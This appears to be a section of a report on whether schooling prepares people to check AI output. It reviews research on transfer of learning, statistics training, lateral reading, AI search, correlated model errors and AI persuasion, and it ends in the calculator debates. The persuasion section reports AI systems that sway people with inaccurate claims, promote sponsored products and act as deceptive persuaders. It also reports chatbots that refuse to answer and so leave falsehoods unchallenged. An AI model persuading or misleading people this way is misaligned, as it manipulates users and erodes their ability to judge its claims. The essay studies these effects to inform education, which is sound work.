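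People who oversee AI usually work without a hint. A referee reading a draft gets no reminder that it has the same flaw as an argument she once criticized in a history lesson. Employers could easily supply some hints, for example by adding the question "compared with what?" to the review form. But whoever writes the form has to foresee the kind of mistake the system will make, and a hint doesn't help someone who never learned the idea it refers to.

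People can also carry over a bad idea when the resemblance between two problems is misleading. In a further experiment, Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to solve the general's problem themselves and then use it as a hint for the tumour problem. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Ten of them went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading out the treatment doesn't work, because the healthy tissue in the path still receives as much radiation as the tumour.

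### Chess, music and memory games

Another approach is to train general mental abilities directly. Much of the research concerns working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information while thinking. Chess and music lessons are supposed to work similarly, by exercising memory, concentration and reasoning. Sala and Gobet report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. As with Latin, this could simply be because clever people take up chess.

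Sala and Gobet pooled the experiments in which researchers gave children such training and then tested their school results and other mental abilities. The size of the benefit depended heavily on what the other children in the experiment were doing:

| Training | All experiments | Compared with children who did nothing new | Compared with children who did another new activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 SD | not given separately | 0.10 SD (one study) |
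| Music | 0.16 SD | 0.25 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Working memory | 0.12 SD | 0.18 SD | 0.05 SD |

Suppose three similar classes take a reasoning test twice, and the standard deviation is 10 marks. The first class carries on as usual and gains two marks from having seen the test before. The second spends two hours a week learning chess from an enthusiastic visitor and gains five. The third spends the same hours learning to juggle with an equally enthusiastic visitor and also gains five. Chess seems to add three marks, or 0.3 SD, when compared with the first class, but nothing when compared with the third. The extra three marks must have come from something chess and juggling share, such as the attention, the novelty or the children's belief that they had been specially chosen. Researchers call the first class a passive control group and the juggling class an active control group.

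An active control group could hide a real benefit if its own activity also trained the mind, but then a school would have no reason to prefer chess to juggling. Comparisons with active control groups can also detect an effect when there is one. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, which is near transfer, by 0.44 SD against active control groups and 0.46 SD against passive ones. Comparisons with active control groups did not show far transfer.

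Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later combined 14 meta-analyses, each of which pooled many experiments. The meta-analyses covered nearly 22,000 people and added video games and exercise games to the list. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 SD in the raw results. It fell to zero when Gobet and Sala counted only experiments with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor positive results.

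Defenders of brain training say that programmes differ, so a single average could conceal a few that work. Barnett and Ceci's objection to a single number supports this argument. Gobet and Sala reply that the results vary no more than they would by chance. They describe a textbook demonstration in which a computer generated the results of 30 studies from one true correlation of 0.33 between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. Because the samples were small, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. The link also seemed stronger in large organisations, and a reader could easily have built a theory on that chance pattern.

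Their case is strong for working memory and music, but weaker for chess, where the corrected figure is based on three samples. It concerns fairly short programmes in which people practise one activity in the hope of a general gain, not courses that teach people how to reason.

### Courses, degrees and years of school

Programmes that teach critical thinking directly became popular in American schools in the 1980s. Many ran for about three years, with several hours a week of puzzles, mystery stories or discussion. Willingham (2008), in *Critical Thinking*, reports that pupils mainly improved on the kinds of problem they had practised, and that the benefit dropped quickly as the test problems became less similar. Many evaluations were also weak. Two reviewers found only eight acceptable evaluations of one well-known programme, Philosophy for Children, and three of those had clear faults. Of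 the other five, three measured reasoning, and two of those three found a gain.

A larger review, *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015), is more encouraging. It pooled 341 results and found an average gain of 0.30 SD on standardised tests of critical thinking. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all seemed to help. In a typical test, students read a short passage and decide whether a conclusion follows from it, or identify what the writer has assumed. Someone contesting a ruling needs to do both. But students taking the test know that there is an argument to judge, which is in effect Gick and Holyoak's hint, and they have all the facts they need to judge it. An overseer, without that hint, reads a fluent draft that is probably right and may be wrong only because of something it leaves out.

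Whole degrees seem to improve critical thinking more than single courses do. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) combined 71 research reports and estimated that students gain about 0.59 standard deviations on similar tests over four years. Few of the studies followed people of the same age who did not go to college, so some of the gain may come from growing up. The more recent studies also found smaller gains.

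The best evidence for a broad effect comes from schooling itself. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, analysed 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Some of the studies used reforms that made pupils stay at school longer, and others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The pupils in these studies had not chosen their extra schooling, which largely removes the self-selection problem found in research on Latin. Each additional year raised IQ by roughly one to five points (0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations), depending on the method.

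Unlike chess, a year of school raises IQ. It includes hundreds of hours of reading, calculating, classifying and explaining, so it shares far more with an intelligence test than a chess course does. Willingham suggests in his American Educator article that schooling may improve a collection of fairly specific skills that together make up the test score. A high score does not make someone a good overseer, however. The inexperienced radiologists who were so often misled by wrong suggestions had all completed medical school.

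Some researchers think all these tests measure transfer in the wrong way. Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, point out that most experiments ask people to solve a new problem without books, colleagues or a second attempt. They propose measuring "preparation for future learning", which is how well earlier education equips someone to learn the next thing. In one study they describe, ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students planned how to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups produced poor plans. When asked what they would want to find out, the children mostly had questions about the birds, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about the habitat and the other species that eagles depend on.

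This is closer to how people oversee AI, since a referee can look up the law and a claimant can ask an adviser or another AI system what a ruling means. But the eagle study measured the questions people asked, not what they did with the answers. College students also differ from children in more than their schooling. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* notes that some researchers find transfer hard to detect while others see it everywhere, and the choice of measure helps explain why.

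### Why people miss what two problems share

Willingham explains the failures of transfer by distinguishing a problem's surface structure from its deep structure. The surface structure is what the problem appears to be about, and the deep structure is what it takes to solve it. In Willingham's example, a school marching band has between 45 and 200 members. When they line up in rows of 12, eight or three, one member is always left over, but rows of five come out even. The number of members must therefore be one more than a multiple of 24, the smallest number divisible by 12, eight and three. Of the possibilities (49, 73, 97, 121, 145, 169 and 193), only 145 is divisible by five.

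Only 19% of the people in the experiment solved the band problem, even though they had just read a worked solution, using the same method, to a problem about buying vegetables for a garden. Readers interpret new text using what they already know about its topic, which usually helps them understand it quickly. Here it made them think of bands and parades rather than common multiples. A hint that the garden problem was similar raised the success rate to just 35%, far less than the fortress hint achieved, because it told people which method to use but they still had to carry out a calculation they had seen only once.

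People recognise deep structure when they know it very well. In another puzzle, a treasure hunter must find his way out of a cave with only a torch, a bag and a few other common items. About 75% of American students thought of leaving a trail of sand, compared with 25% of Chinese students. The researchers' explanation was that most of the Americans had grown up with the tale of Hansel and Gretel. The Chinese students did better on a puzzle based on a Chinese folk tale. Students had applied an idea from a childhood story to a different subject, many years later and without a hint.

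Teachers can speed this up by having pupils compare examples, which draws attention to what the examples share. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote such transfer. In an experiment described in the American Educator article, business students read about a shipping dispute and a holiday plan, both settled with the same type of contract. Two weeks later, those who had compared the two stories were more likely to use that type of contract in a new negotiation than those who had only read them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that the better people could describe what two stories had in common, the more likely they were to solve a third problem of the same kind.

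Willingham concludes that schools should teach specific reasoning skills within subjects. He suggests they list the tasks that show good thinking in each subject, such as asking who wrote a historical document, for whom and why. They would then identify the knowledge each task requires, put the tasks in order, and decide which to revisit in later years. Within three years, pupils forget about half of what they learned in half a school year, so he recommends three to five years of practice for skills that must last. The NSW Department of Education's *Teaching critical thinking* (2021) supports his main idea, reporting that critical thinking builds on knowledge and expertise in a subject.

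Even rules that sound universal take subject knowledge to apply. Anyone can memorise "keep everything else the same", but applying it means knowing what else might matter. In one experiment that Willingham describes, 13- and 14-year-olds designed better tests of what keeps imaginary creatures alive than of how fast swimming pools cool, probably because they knew more about food and predators than about surface area and volume.

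His 2008 article goes too far, however, in denying that people have any critical thinking skills they can use regardless of context. According to its own notes, scientists with doctorates reason better than other people even about unfamiliar material. The article also describes an experiment in which children aged about seven to ten learned to change one thing at a time while testing springs. Seven months later, they could still do it with different materials and a different experimenter. The skill didn't transfer very far, because the tests all involved designing experiments, which reminded the children what to do. But the experiment does show that a skill taught in one setting can last beyond the lesson and be used with other materials.

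### Reasoning tools that travel

The strongest evidence for such skills comes from training in statistics. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on problems from everyday life. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen 12% since the chief took office. The students had to choose the fact that would most weaken this defence, which was that crime had fallen 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size. A student in the habit of looking for a comparison could answer this without knowing anything about policing.

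Over two years, the psychology students' scores on statistical and methodological problems rose by about 70% and the medical students' by about 25%, while the law and chemistry students' scores hardly changed. All four groups were doing difficult intellectual work, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gains. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with small samples, chance variation and causes that are hard to separate, while chemists can usually control their materials. The law students did improve at reasoning about "if" and "only if", as did the medical and psychology students. Students learned the kinds of reasoning their training required and could then apply them outside their subject, for example to crime figures.

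The test still differed from real oversight, because the students knew they were being tested. Researchers in Richard Nisbett's group avoided this problem by telephoning students at home, supposedly for a survey about sport. Students near the end of a statistics course gave more statistical answers to some of the questions than students who had just begun it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* describes similar results for a question about someone who has a wonderful first meal at a restaurant and is disappointed when she returns. First-year students almost always looked for a cause, such as a new chef. Those who had taken a statistics course often suggested that the first meal had been a lucky one, and graduate students with two or three courses usually did. When an AI system does brilliantly in a brief trial, an overseer likewise needs to consider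 that the result may have been lucky.

Statistical ideas may carry over well to new subjects because people already have a rough version of them. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) found that people reason statistically more often when the role of chance is obvious. Most people know that two throws can't show whether a die is loaded, yet they will call a pupil bad at maths after two poor tests. Teachers then have to show pupils that an idea they already accept also applies where chance is harder to see.

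Training may not change people's first impressions. In *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, Neilens (2005) taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Their reasoning about everyday problems improved, but their bias disappeared only in their written justifications. If that holds for people who check AI work, it is a reason to have them write down why they accept a draft before they sign it.

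The idea of a control group has one of the best records of any particular thinking tool for carrying over from one subject to another. Lehman and colleagues found that people carried it over to everyday problems. Children can learn a simple version of it. Understanding it would also help people spot a common mistake in reports of every kind, crediting a policy or product with a change that would have happened anyway.

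Base rates, which state how common something is to begin with, are harder to teach, but using counts instead of percentages helps a great deal. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) compared people who learned to put numbers into a formula with people who learned to turn percentages into counts, such as "30 wrong outputs in every 1,000". Both groups could solve new problems, but those who used counts learned more and remembered it longer. However, the problems supplied the base rate, so the experiment did not test whether people would realise they needed one and then find it, as an overseer must.

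People commit the sunk cost fallacy when they continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, found that a short lesson helped people avoid this with both money and time. Some effects showed up weeks later in a telephone survey, though it relied on people's own accounts of what they had done. The lesson would be of little use for finding an error in a draft, but more useful to a manager deciding whether to abandon an AI system that cost millions and doesn't work.

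One experiment came closer to the conditions of oversight. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, had graduate students play a training game about confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already believes. Some played it before and some after working on a business case in an ordinary course. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told the students it was connected to the game. Those who had already played were less likely to choose the option that the one-sided evidence seemed to support. To test AI oversight in a similar way, researchers could put a flawed AI report into ordinary coursework some weeks after a lesson on control groups and count how many students object.

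## Subject knowledge, looking things up and resisting persuasion

Even a rule as general as "keep everything else the same" takes subject knowledge to apply, but an AI system can now supply such knowledge in seconds. If anyone can ask a chatbot how a swimming pool loses heat, or what the law says about resigning from a job, schools could perhaps stop making pupils learn facts. That argument makes four assumptions:

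- AI systems can supply the facts people need.
- People will realise when they need one.
- A fact someone has just read is as useful for thinking as one they have known for years.
- People can tell when the AI is wrong, or it is wrong so rarely that they don't have to.

AI systems already do well at supplying facts, even on questions chosen to trip them up. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six popular chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories they were asked about, all spread by China, Iran or Russia.

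People are less likely to realise when they need a fact. Suppose a draft ruling says that a claimant on a zero-hours contract refused two shifts and therefore left work voluntarily. A reader who knows that such contracts usually let workers turn down shifts can see that the conclusion doesn't follow. A reader who doesn't know this could look it up, but the sentence reads smoothly and gives her no reason to. Memorising facts doesn't fully solve the problem, since most of the students who had just learned the fortress story failed to use it on the tumour puzzle, but people can't recall a fact they never learned.

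### Reading with and without background knowledge

Working memory holds only a handful of items at a time. Knowledge in long-term memory eases this limit by letting people combine several items into one, which psychologists call chunking. Few people could glance at 194519691989 and repeat all 12 digits. But someone who recognises the years of the end of the Second World War, the first Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall has only three things to remember.

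Knowledge also lets readers infer what a writer has left out. A ruling, for example, does not explain what a shift is or why a contract matters. Knowing a fact is often more useful than being able to look it up, because a reader who has to look up five terms in one paragraph must keep each definition in mind while she finds her place again, and she may lose track of the argument.

The best-known evidence comes from a study of pupils reading about baseball. Recht and Leslie (1988) divided 64 junior high school pupils into four groups of 16: good readers who knew a lot about baseball, good readers who knew little, poor readers who knew a lot, and poor readers who knew little. The pupils silently read an account of half an inning, then retold it and acted it out with figures. Later they summarised the game and sorted sentences from the text by importance. Pupils who knew a lot about baseball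 did better on every measure. Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading (Plus, Tips for Teachers)* reports that among pupils who knew little about baseball, the good readers could recall and summarise no more than the poor ones.

The study can't establish that knowledge matters and reading skill hardly does, though people often draw that conclusion from it. With only 16 pupils in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit of reading skill. An account of a baseball game also relies on specialist knowledge more than most texts do, and the pupils who knew the sport may have been more interested. *Some context on context* (2020), an essay on a reading scientist's website, adds that the popular interpretation encourages the idea that readers need not pay close attention to the text. Inattentive reading would be dangerous in an overseer, who might misread a ruling by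 assuming it says what it ought to.

A single story also can't show whether broad knowledge makes people better readers in general, but a study in Colorado came closer to testing that. Grissmer, White and colleagues (2023) followed children who had applied to nine popular charter schools, which receive public money but have more freedom than ordinary public schools. The schools use Core Knowledge, a curriculum that specifies what pupils should learn each year in history, science and other subjects. Lotteries decided which children got a kindergarten place, so the winners and losers should have been similar at the start. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of a randomized controlled trial of Core Knowledge charter schools* reports 688 winners and 1,143 losers.

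*How Building Knowledge Boosts Literacy and Learning*, the researchers' own account in Education Next, reports that in grades three to six, lottery winners who enrolled scored 16 percentile points higher in reading (about 0.4 SD) than comparable children who had lost. In fifth-grade science, winning the lottery raised scores by 0.15 SD on average, and attending the school raised them by an estimated 0.30 SD. The first figure is lower because it includes the many winners who never enrolled. At one school in a low-income district, attending raised English scores by 1.30 SD and mathematics scores by 1.00 SD. These effects are very large, but they come from a single school, and only 8% of the children in the whole study were from low-income families.

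The lottery tested the schools as a whole, including their teachers and the other pupils, so it can't show that the curriculum caused the gains. About half of the winners turned down their places, as The Hechinger Report's *Inside the latest reading study that everyone is talking about* points out, and nobody knows how much those children would have benefited. Tes notes the paper's own caveat that it provides no experimental evidence about regular schools. The results make it more plausible that several years of learning about the world improve reading, but they don't show how much of that learning a pupil with a chatbot could skip.

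### Why fact-checkers beat historians

Historians can be poor judges of a website, even though they know a great deal and read documents closely for a living. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate sources online. In one task, the participants compared articles about bullying from two doctors' organisations, the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, which has at most 500. The College broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another, they looked at a website about the minimum wage that presented itself as the work of a research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels was behind it.

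| Group | Average score on the College's site (out of 2) | Average score on the minimum-wage site (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The historians mostly stayed on the page and read it carefully. Seven of the ten commented on the references at the bottom of the College's article, which several took as a sign that they could trust the article. The fact-checkers left the page after about half a minute, opened new tabs and looked for what other people said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, and the fact-checkers learned more from it in less time.

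This is good evidence that knowledge and careful reading aren't enough, although the groups were small and the tasks resembled what fact-checkers do at work. It is weaker evidence that knowledge is unnecessary. Lateral readers have to choose among search results, which is easier for someone who knows which newspapers and organisations have a good record. Wineburg and McGrew also cite a study in which people who knew more about cars were better at finding errors in Wikipedia articles on car engines. Lateral reading is most useful for finding out who is behind a claim and what they want. An AI-drafted benefits ruling has no hidden sponsor, and whoever checks it has to know whether the law and the facts support it.

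Pupils can learn lateral reading quickly. In a trial with about 500 American high school students, half took six 50-minute lessons in it and the rest followed the usual curriculum. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that those who took the lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the possible points. Google's charitable arm funded the study, and the researchers were testing their own curriculum.

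Wineburg (Education Week, 2023) describes a Canadian study in which seven hours of lessons produced a sixfold increase in pupils' use of fact-checking techniques such as lateral reading. Such an increase can be less impressive than it sounds, because a rise from 5% of pupils to 30% would be sixfold and still leave out most of the class. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a course that 2,278 Canadian pupils completed, but only 316 of them were in classes that the researchers could compare with a control group taught by the same teacher.

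### When the second opinion also comes from AI

Lateral reading depends on finding sources independent of the page being checked. The fact-checkers of 2017 chose from a search engine's list of links, but now the search engine often writes an answer itself. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same queries on Google in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share answered by AI in the United States rose from 42% to 67%. The AI answers were less varied than traditional results and cited more sources with low credibility. In a month of browsing data from 900 Americans, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary in only about 1% of visits.

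A reader who checks a claim by glancing at the summary has done little to compare it with other sources. The links may also make her trust the summary more than she should. Aral and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding references increased people's trust in AI search results even when the references were wrong, just as the College's footnotes had reassured the historians. NPR cites research that found that about one in nine claims in Google's summaries were not supported by the cited sources.

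But AI can also make checking easier. In NPR's test, chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than a page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. The digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his expertise, and that telling a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer. The choice of chatbot also matters. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, mainly because they often refused to answer, while Western chatbots failed 24% of the time.

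Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and let them check the answers in any way they liked. The chatbot was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Eighty-two people looked at ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never did. Whether someone checked an answer depended on the person, especially on how much they trusted chatbots, and hardly at all on whether the answer was right.

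People who consulted another AI source were more accurate overall, while those who visited more ordinary websites were not. The benefit of a second AI was clear only when the first chatbot was right, and the second helped people accept the first chatbot's answer. When the first chatbot was wrong, neither kind of checking made a clear difference. Search results are confusing for the questions tested, so ordinary websites may be more useful for easier questions.

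Two AI systems can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors.

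Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 such questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about one. When they agree, they will therefore be right more than 99% of the time. If they miss the same ten questions and give the same wrong answer to six of them, they will agree on 96 questions and be right on 90 of those. Agreement then raises the chance that an answer is right from 90% to only about 94%. Real pairs of models probably fall between these extremes.

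A user can catch some errors by asking a model about a claim and then about its opposite. If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses this test on pairs of models, but notes that it cannot detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Catching that error requires outside evidence, such as the original document, or someone who knows the subject. Many people now think of checking as a habit and overlook the knowledge it requires. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less improvement in judging whether it was accurate. One student treated agreement between different AI responses as a way of checking.

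Schools can adapt lateral reading to AI by teaching pupils to open the cited source and check that it supports the AI's claim. In the Digital Inquiry Group's lesson *AI Chatbot Claims*, pupils investigate a chatbot's claims this way. The classroom trials of lateral reading tested pupils on websites, so it is unknown whether the gains carry over to chatbots.

### Arguing with an AI system

A person who contests a decision also has to answer the reply. An AI system defending the decision may be more persuasive than any human official. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the views of 4,055 participants on British policy questions, in written conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an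 unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. After it, they improved on their earlier results by only one point, which could be due to chance.

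The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, in replies that averaged 294 words and began almost at once. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A claimant may therefore do better if she can take a written explanation away and answer one claim at a time, although the experiment restricted the AI's replies and did not test giving readers more time to think. When participants answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

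### Being persuaded and being misled

Someone who changes her mind for a good reason has been persuaded but not misled, which would mean coming to believe something false. Hackenburg and colleagues mainly measured persuasion, on policy questions that have no agreed right answer, so a large shift in opinion doesn't by itself mean that the AI deceived anyone.

Their other measurements are more worrying for oversight. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader said false things. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

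Any defence against persuasion should therefore make people reject false claims without rejecting true ones. Suppose an AI system makes 20 claims and four are false. A listener who believes everything ends up with four false beliefs. If a warning leads her to reject half the claims at random, on average she avoids two false beliefs but loses eight true ones. If she knows enough to reject three of the false claims and only one of the true ones, she ends up with 15 true beliefs and one false belief.

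Warnings can reduce AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants before a political conversation with an AI that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48% without significantly reducing their general trust in AI. Also telling people which way the AI would argue gave no detectable extra protection. The experiments did not test whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones, and they measured attitudes only immediately after the warning. Real chatbots might not display such a warning.

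Disclosure may work less well in shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product when an AI was told to promote it, compared with 22.4% using a traditional search page. It concludes that disclosures modelled on existing e-commerce rules appear insufficient. Shoppers choosing between similar products may have less reason to resist than people defending a political opinion.

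Knowledge of the subject seems to help, but only slightly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare the AI's effect with a human's, so they don't show how much knowledge protects people from persuasion in general. People who know more about an issue may also differ in other ways, such as how firmly they hold their opinions.

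It is still an open question whether debate training helps pupils resist persuasion. It is an obvious thing for schools to try because it gives pupils practice at finding the weak point in an argument. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested debaters as persuaders, and a champion at persuading others isn't necessarily hard to persuade or good at spotting a false statistic.

Practice at resisting may be more useful. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes letting people experience AI failures in a mild form. It cites a meta-analysis which found that this kind of training against persuasion also protects people from arguments it didn't cover. The proposal for AI has not been tested, but *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) offers some indirect support. People who had resisted a deceptive AI persuader were much less likely to go along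 with it later, which was not the case with human persuaders. But the people who resisted the AI may have been more suspicious of it from the start.

### What to keep in memory

The knowledge most worth memorising is what people need to notice that something is wrong, because until they notice, they have no reason to look it up. A benefits referee, for example, should remember that the law may treat someone who quit over unpaid wages differently from someone who quit on a whim, but she can look up the section number. Citizens in general probably need to remember the common vocabulary of law, health and money, how the main public institutions work, the right to appeal, which kinds of sources have earned trust, and roughly how large things normally are. They mostly don't need to memorise exact dates, thresholds and case names, unless they are specialists who use them daily.

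This list is an inference from how comprehension works, and researchers have not tested it on the oversight of AI. The baseball study measured memory of a story, and the Colorado lottery study measured scores on state tests. Neither examined whether people who know more find more errors in AI output when they are also free to search. It's also unclear how deep the knowledge should go. Knowing a little about many subjects would prepare pupils for more of the AI output they might meet. But in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. They rated their own familiarity, so some may have known less than they thought. A school that teaches a little of everything could produce many adults who overestimate their knowledge in the same way.

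## Mental arithmetic and estimation: the calculator debates

To notice a wrong figure, people need to know roughly how large things normally are. Schools have mostly trained this sense through arithmetic. Arithmetic was also the first part of the curriculum that a cheap machine could do better than any pupil. Pocket calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, and people who want schools to embrace AI often point out that mathematics survived. Researchers have studied calculators for much longer than chatbots, and some have rigged calculators to give wrong answers to see who noticed.

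### What reformers and their critics predicted

In 1980 the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics published *An Agenda for Action*, which urged schools to make problem solving the focus of mathematics and to use calculators and computers at every age. According to *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981), the council still considered computational skills necessary, and it wanted better materials and better-trained teachers to accompany the calculators and computers.

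Reformers predicted that calculators would let children spend less time on sums and more time thinking about how to solve problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* (1987) describes many parents' and teachers' worry that children would become too dependent on the machines ever to learn to add, subtract, multiply and divide. By then, somewhere between 20% and 50% of American elementary classes were using calculators. *Lets Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986) dismissed the fear as hearsay and cited more than 150 studies of calculator use. It also quoted a remark that many people who doubted the value of calculators in elementary schools were happy to put a microcomputer in every classroom.

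NCTM went further in its 1989 *Curriculum and Evaluation Standards*, asking that every pupil have a suitable calculator at all times and that teachers of young children spend less time on long division and more on estimation and mental arithmetic. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, published a similar argument the same year. *Calculator Use and Incorporation in the Mathematics Classroom* quotes its observation that calculators had already taken over arithmetic and could now do much of the first two years of college mathematics.

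A bolder experiment began in England in 1986, when the Calculator-Aware Number project let young primary pupils use a calculator whenever they liked and their teachers stopped teaching the standard written methods of calculation. The children spent the time on investigations and on working out their own mental methods. The project's leaders insisted that this was much more than an ordinary curriculum with calculators added.

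In the United States, the 1989 standards helped start the dispute known as the "math wars". Critics, including many university mathematicians, argued that pupils who had never mastered written arithmetic would struggle with algebra, which uses the same procedures with letters in place of numbers. For example, a pupil who types 1/3 + 1/4 into a calculator gets 0.5833 but learns nothing about common denominators, which she will need to add 1/x + 1/y. In 1999 about 200 mathematicians and scientists signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw its endorsement of ten mathematics programmes, several of them based on the NCTM standards.

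Some reformers wanted to go further. In a debate published by NCTM, Anthony Ralston argued for abolishing pencil-and-paper arithmetic. His proposed curriculum would be at least as demanding as the existing one, because pupils would develop their own methods of mental arithmetic and use calculators for the rest. He said no significant research suggested that calculators harmed mathematical development at any level.

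President George W. Bush's National Mathematics Advisory Panel reported in 2008 that only 11 studies of calculators met its standards, and all but one were at least 20 years old. These studies showed that calculators had little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over periods of up to a year. The panel still warned that calculators would harm fluency if they kept pupils from learning to calculate automatically, and it asked for better research on the long-term effects of calculator use.

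England, meanwhile, banned calculators from its mathematics tests for 11-year-olds in 2014. Until then, pupils had taken three tests and could use a calculator in one of them. Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests* gives a typical question from the calculator paper, about how much money a boy collects by selling 23 tickets at £2.75 each. BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* reports that Elizabeth Truss, the education minister who announced the ban in 2012, predicted it would make pupils less dependent on calculators for the most basic sums. Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* quotes the government review behind the decision, which recommended calculators only near the end of primary school and only for pupils already secure in written and mental arithmetic.

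Ministers relied on a 2007 international survey. It found that 98% of ten-year-olds in England were allowed to use calculators in mathematics lessons, compared with an international average of 46% (Wired-Gov, 2012). But the 98% would include pupils who used calculators only once a term, so it is weak evidence of how much pupils depended on them.

Opponents of the ban predicted that pupils would lose practice at harder problems. Christine Blower, who led the National Union of Teachers, told BBC News that it would leave pupils "floundering in secondary school". In Tes' *Banning calculators in primary schools a ‘backward step’, academics warn*, Terezinha Nunes of Oxford University predicted that the tests would measure more calculation and less mathematical reasoning. But Russell Hobby of the National Association of Head Teachers thought the change needn't be too disturbing if the test's designers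 allowed for it.

A study from the National Foundation for Educational Research, an English charity that develops tests, suggests that both sides overestimated how much pupils relied on calculators. *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn't add up* (Stacey, 2014) compared two groups of nine- and ten-year-olds of similar ability who took the same test two years apart. The group without calculators scored slightly higher, and pupils did significantly worse without a calculator on only two of the 30 questions. The later group may have had more practice without calculators, since ministers had already announced the ban. The comparison also can't show how the ban affected learning in later years, and later test results can't isolate its effect because England introduced a new national curriculum in the same year.

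### What pupils could do once the calculator was gone

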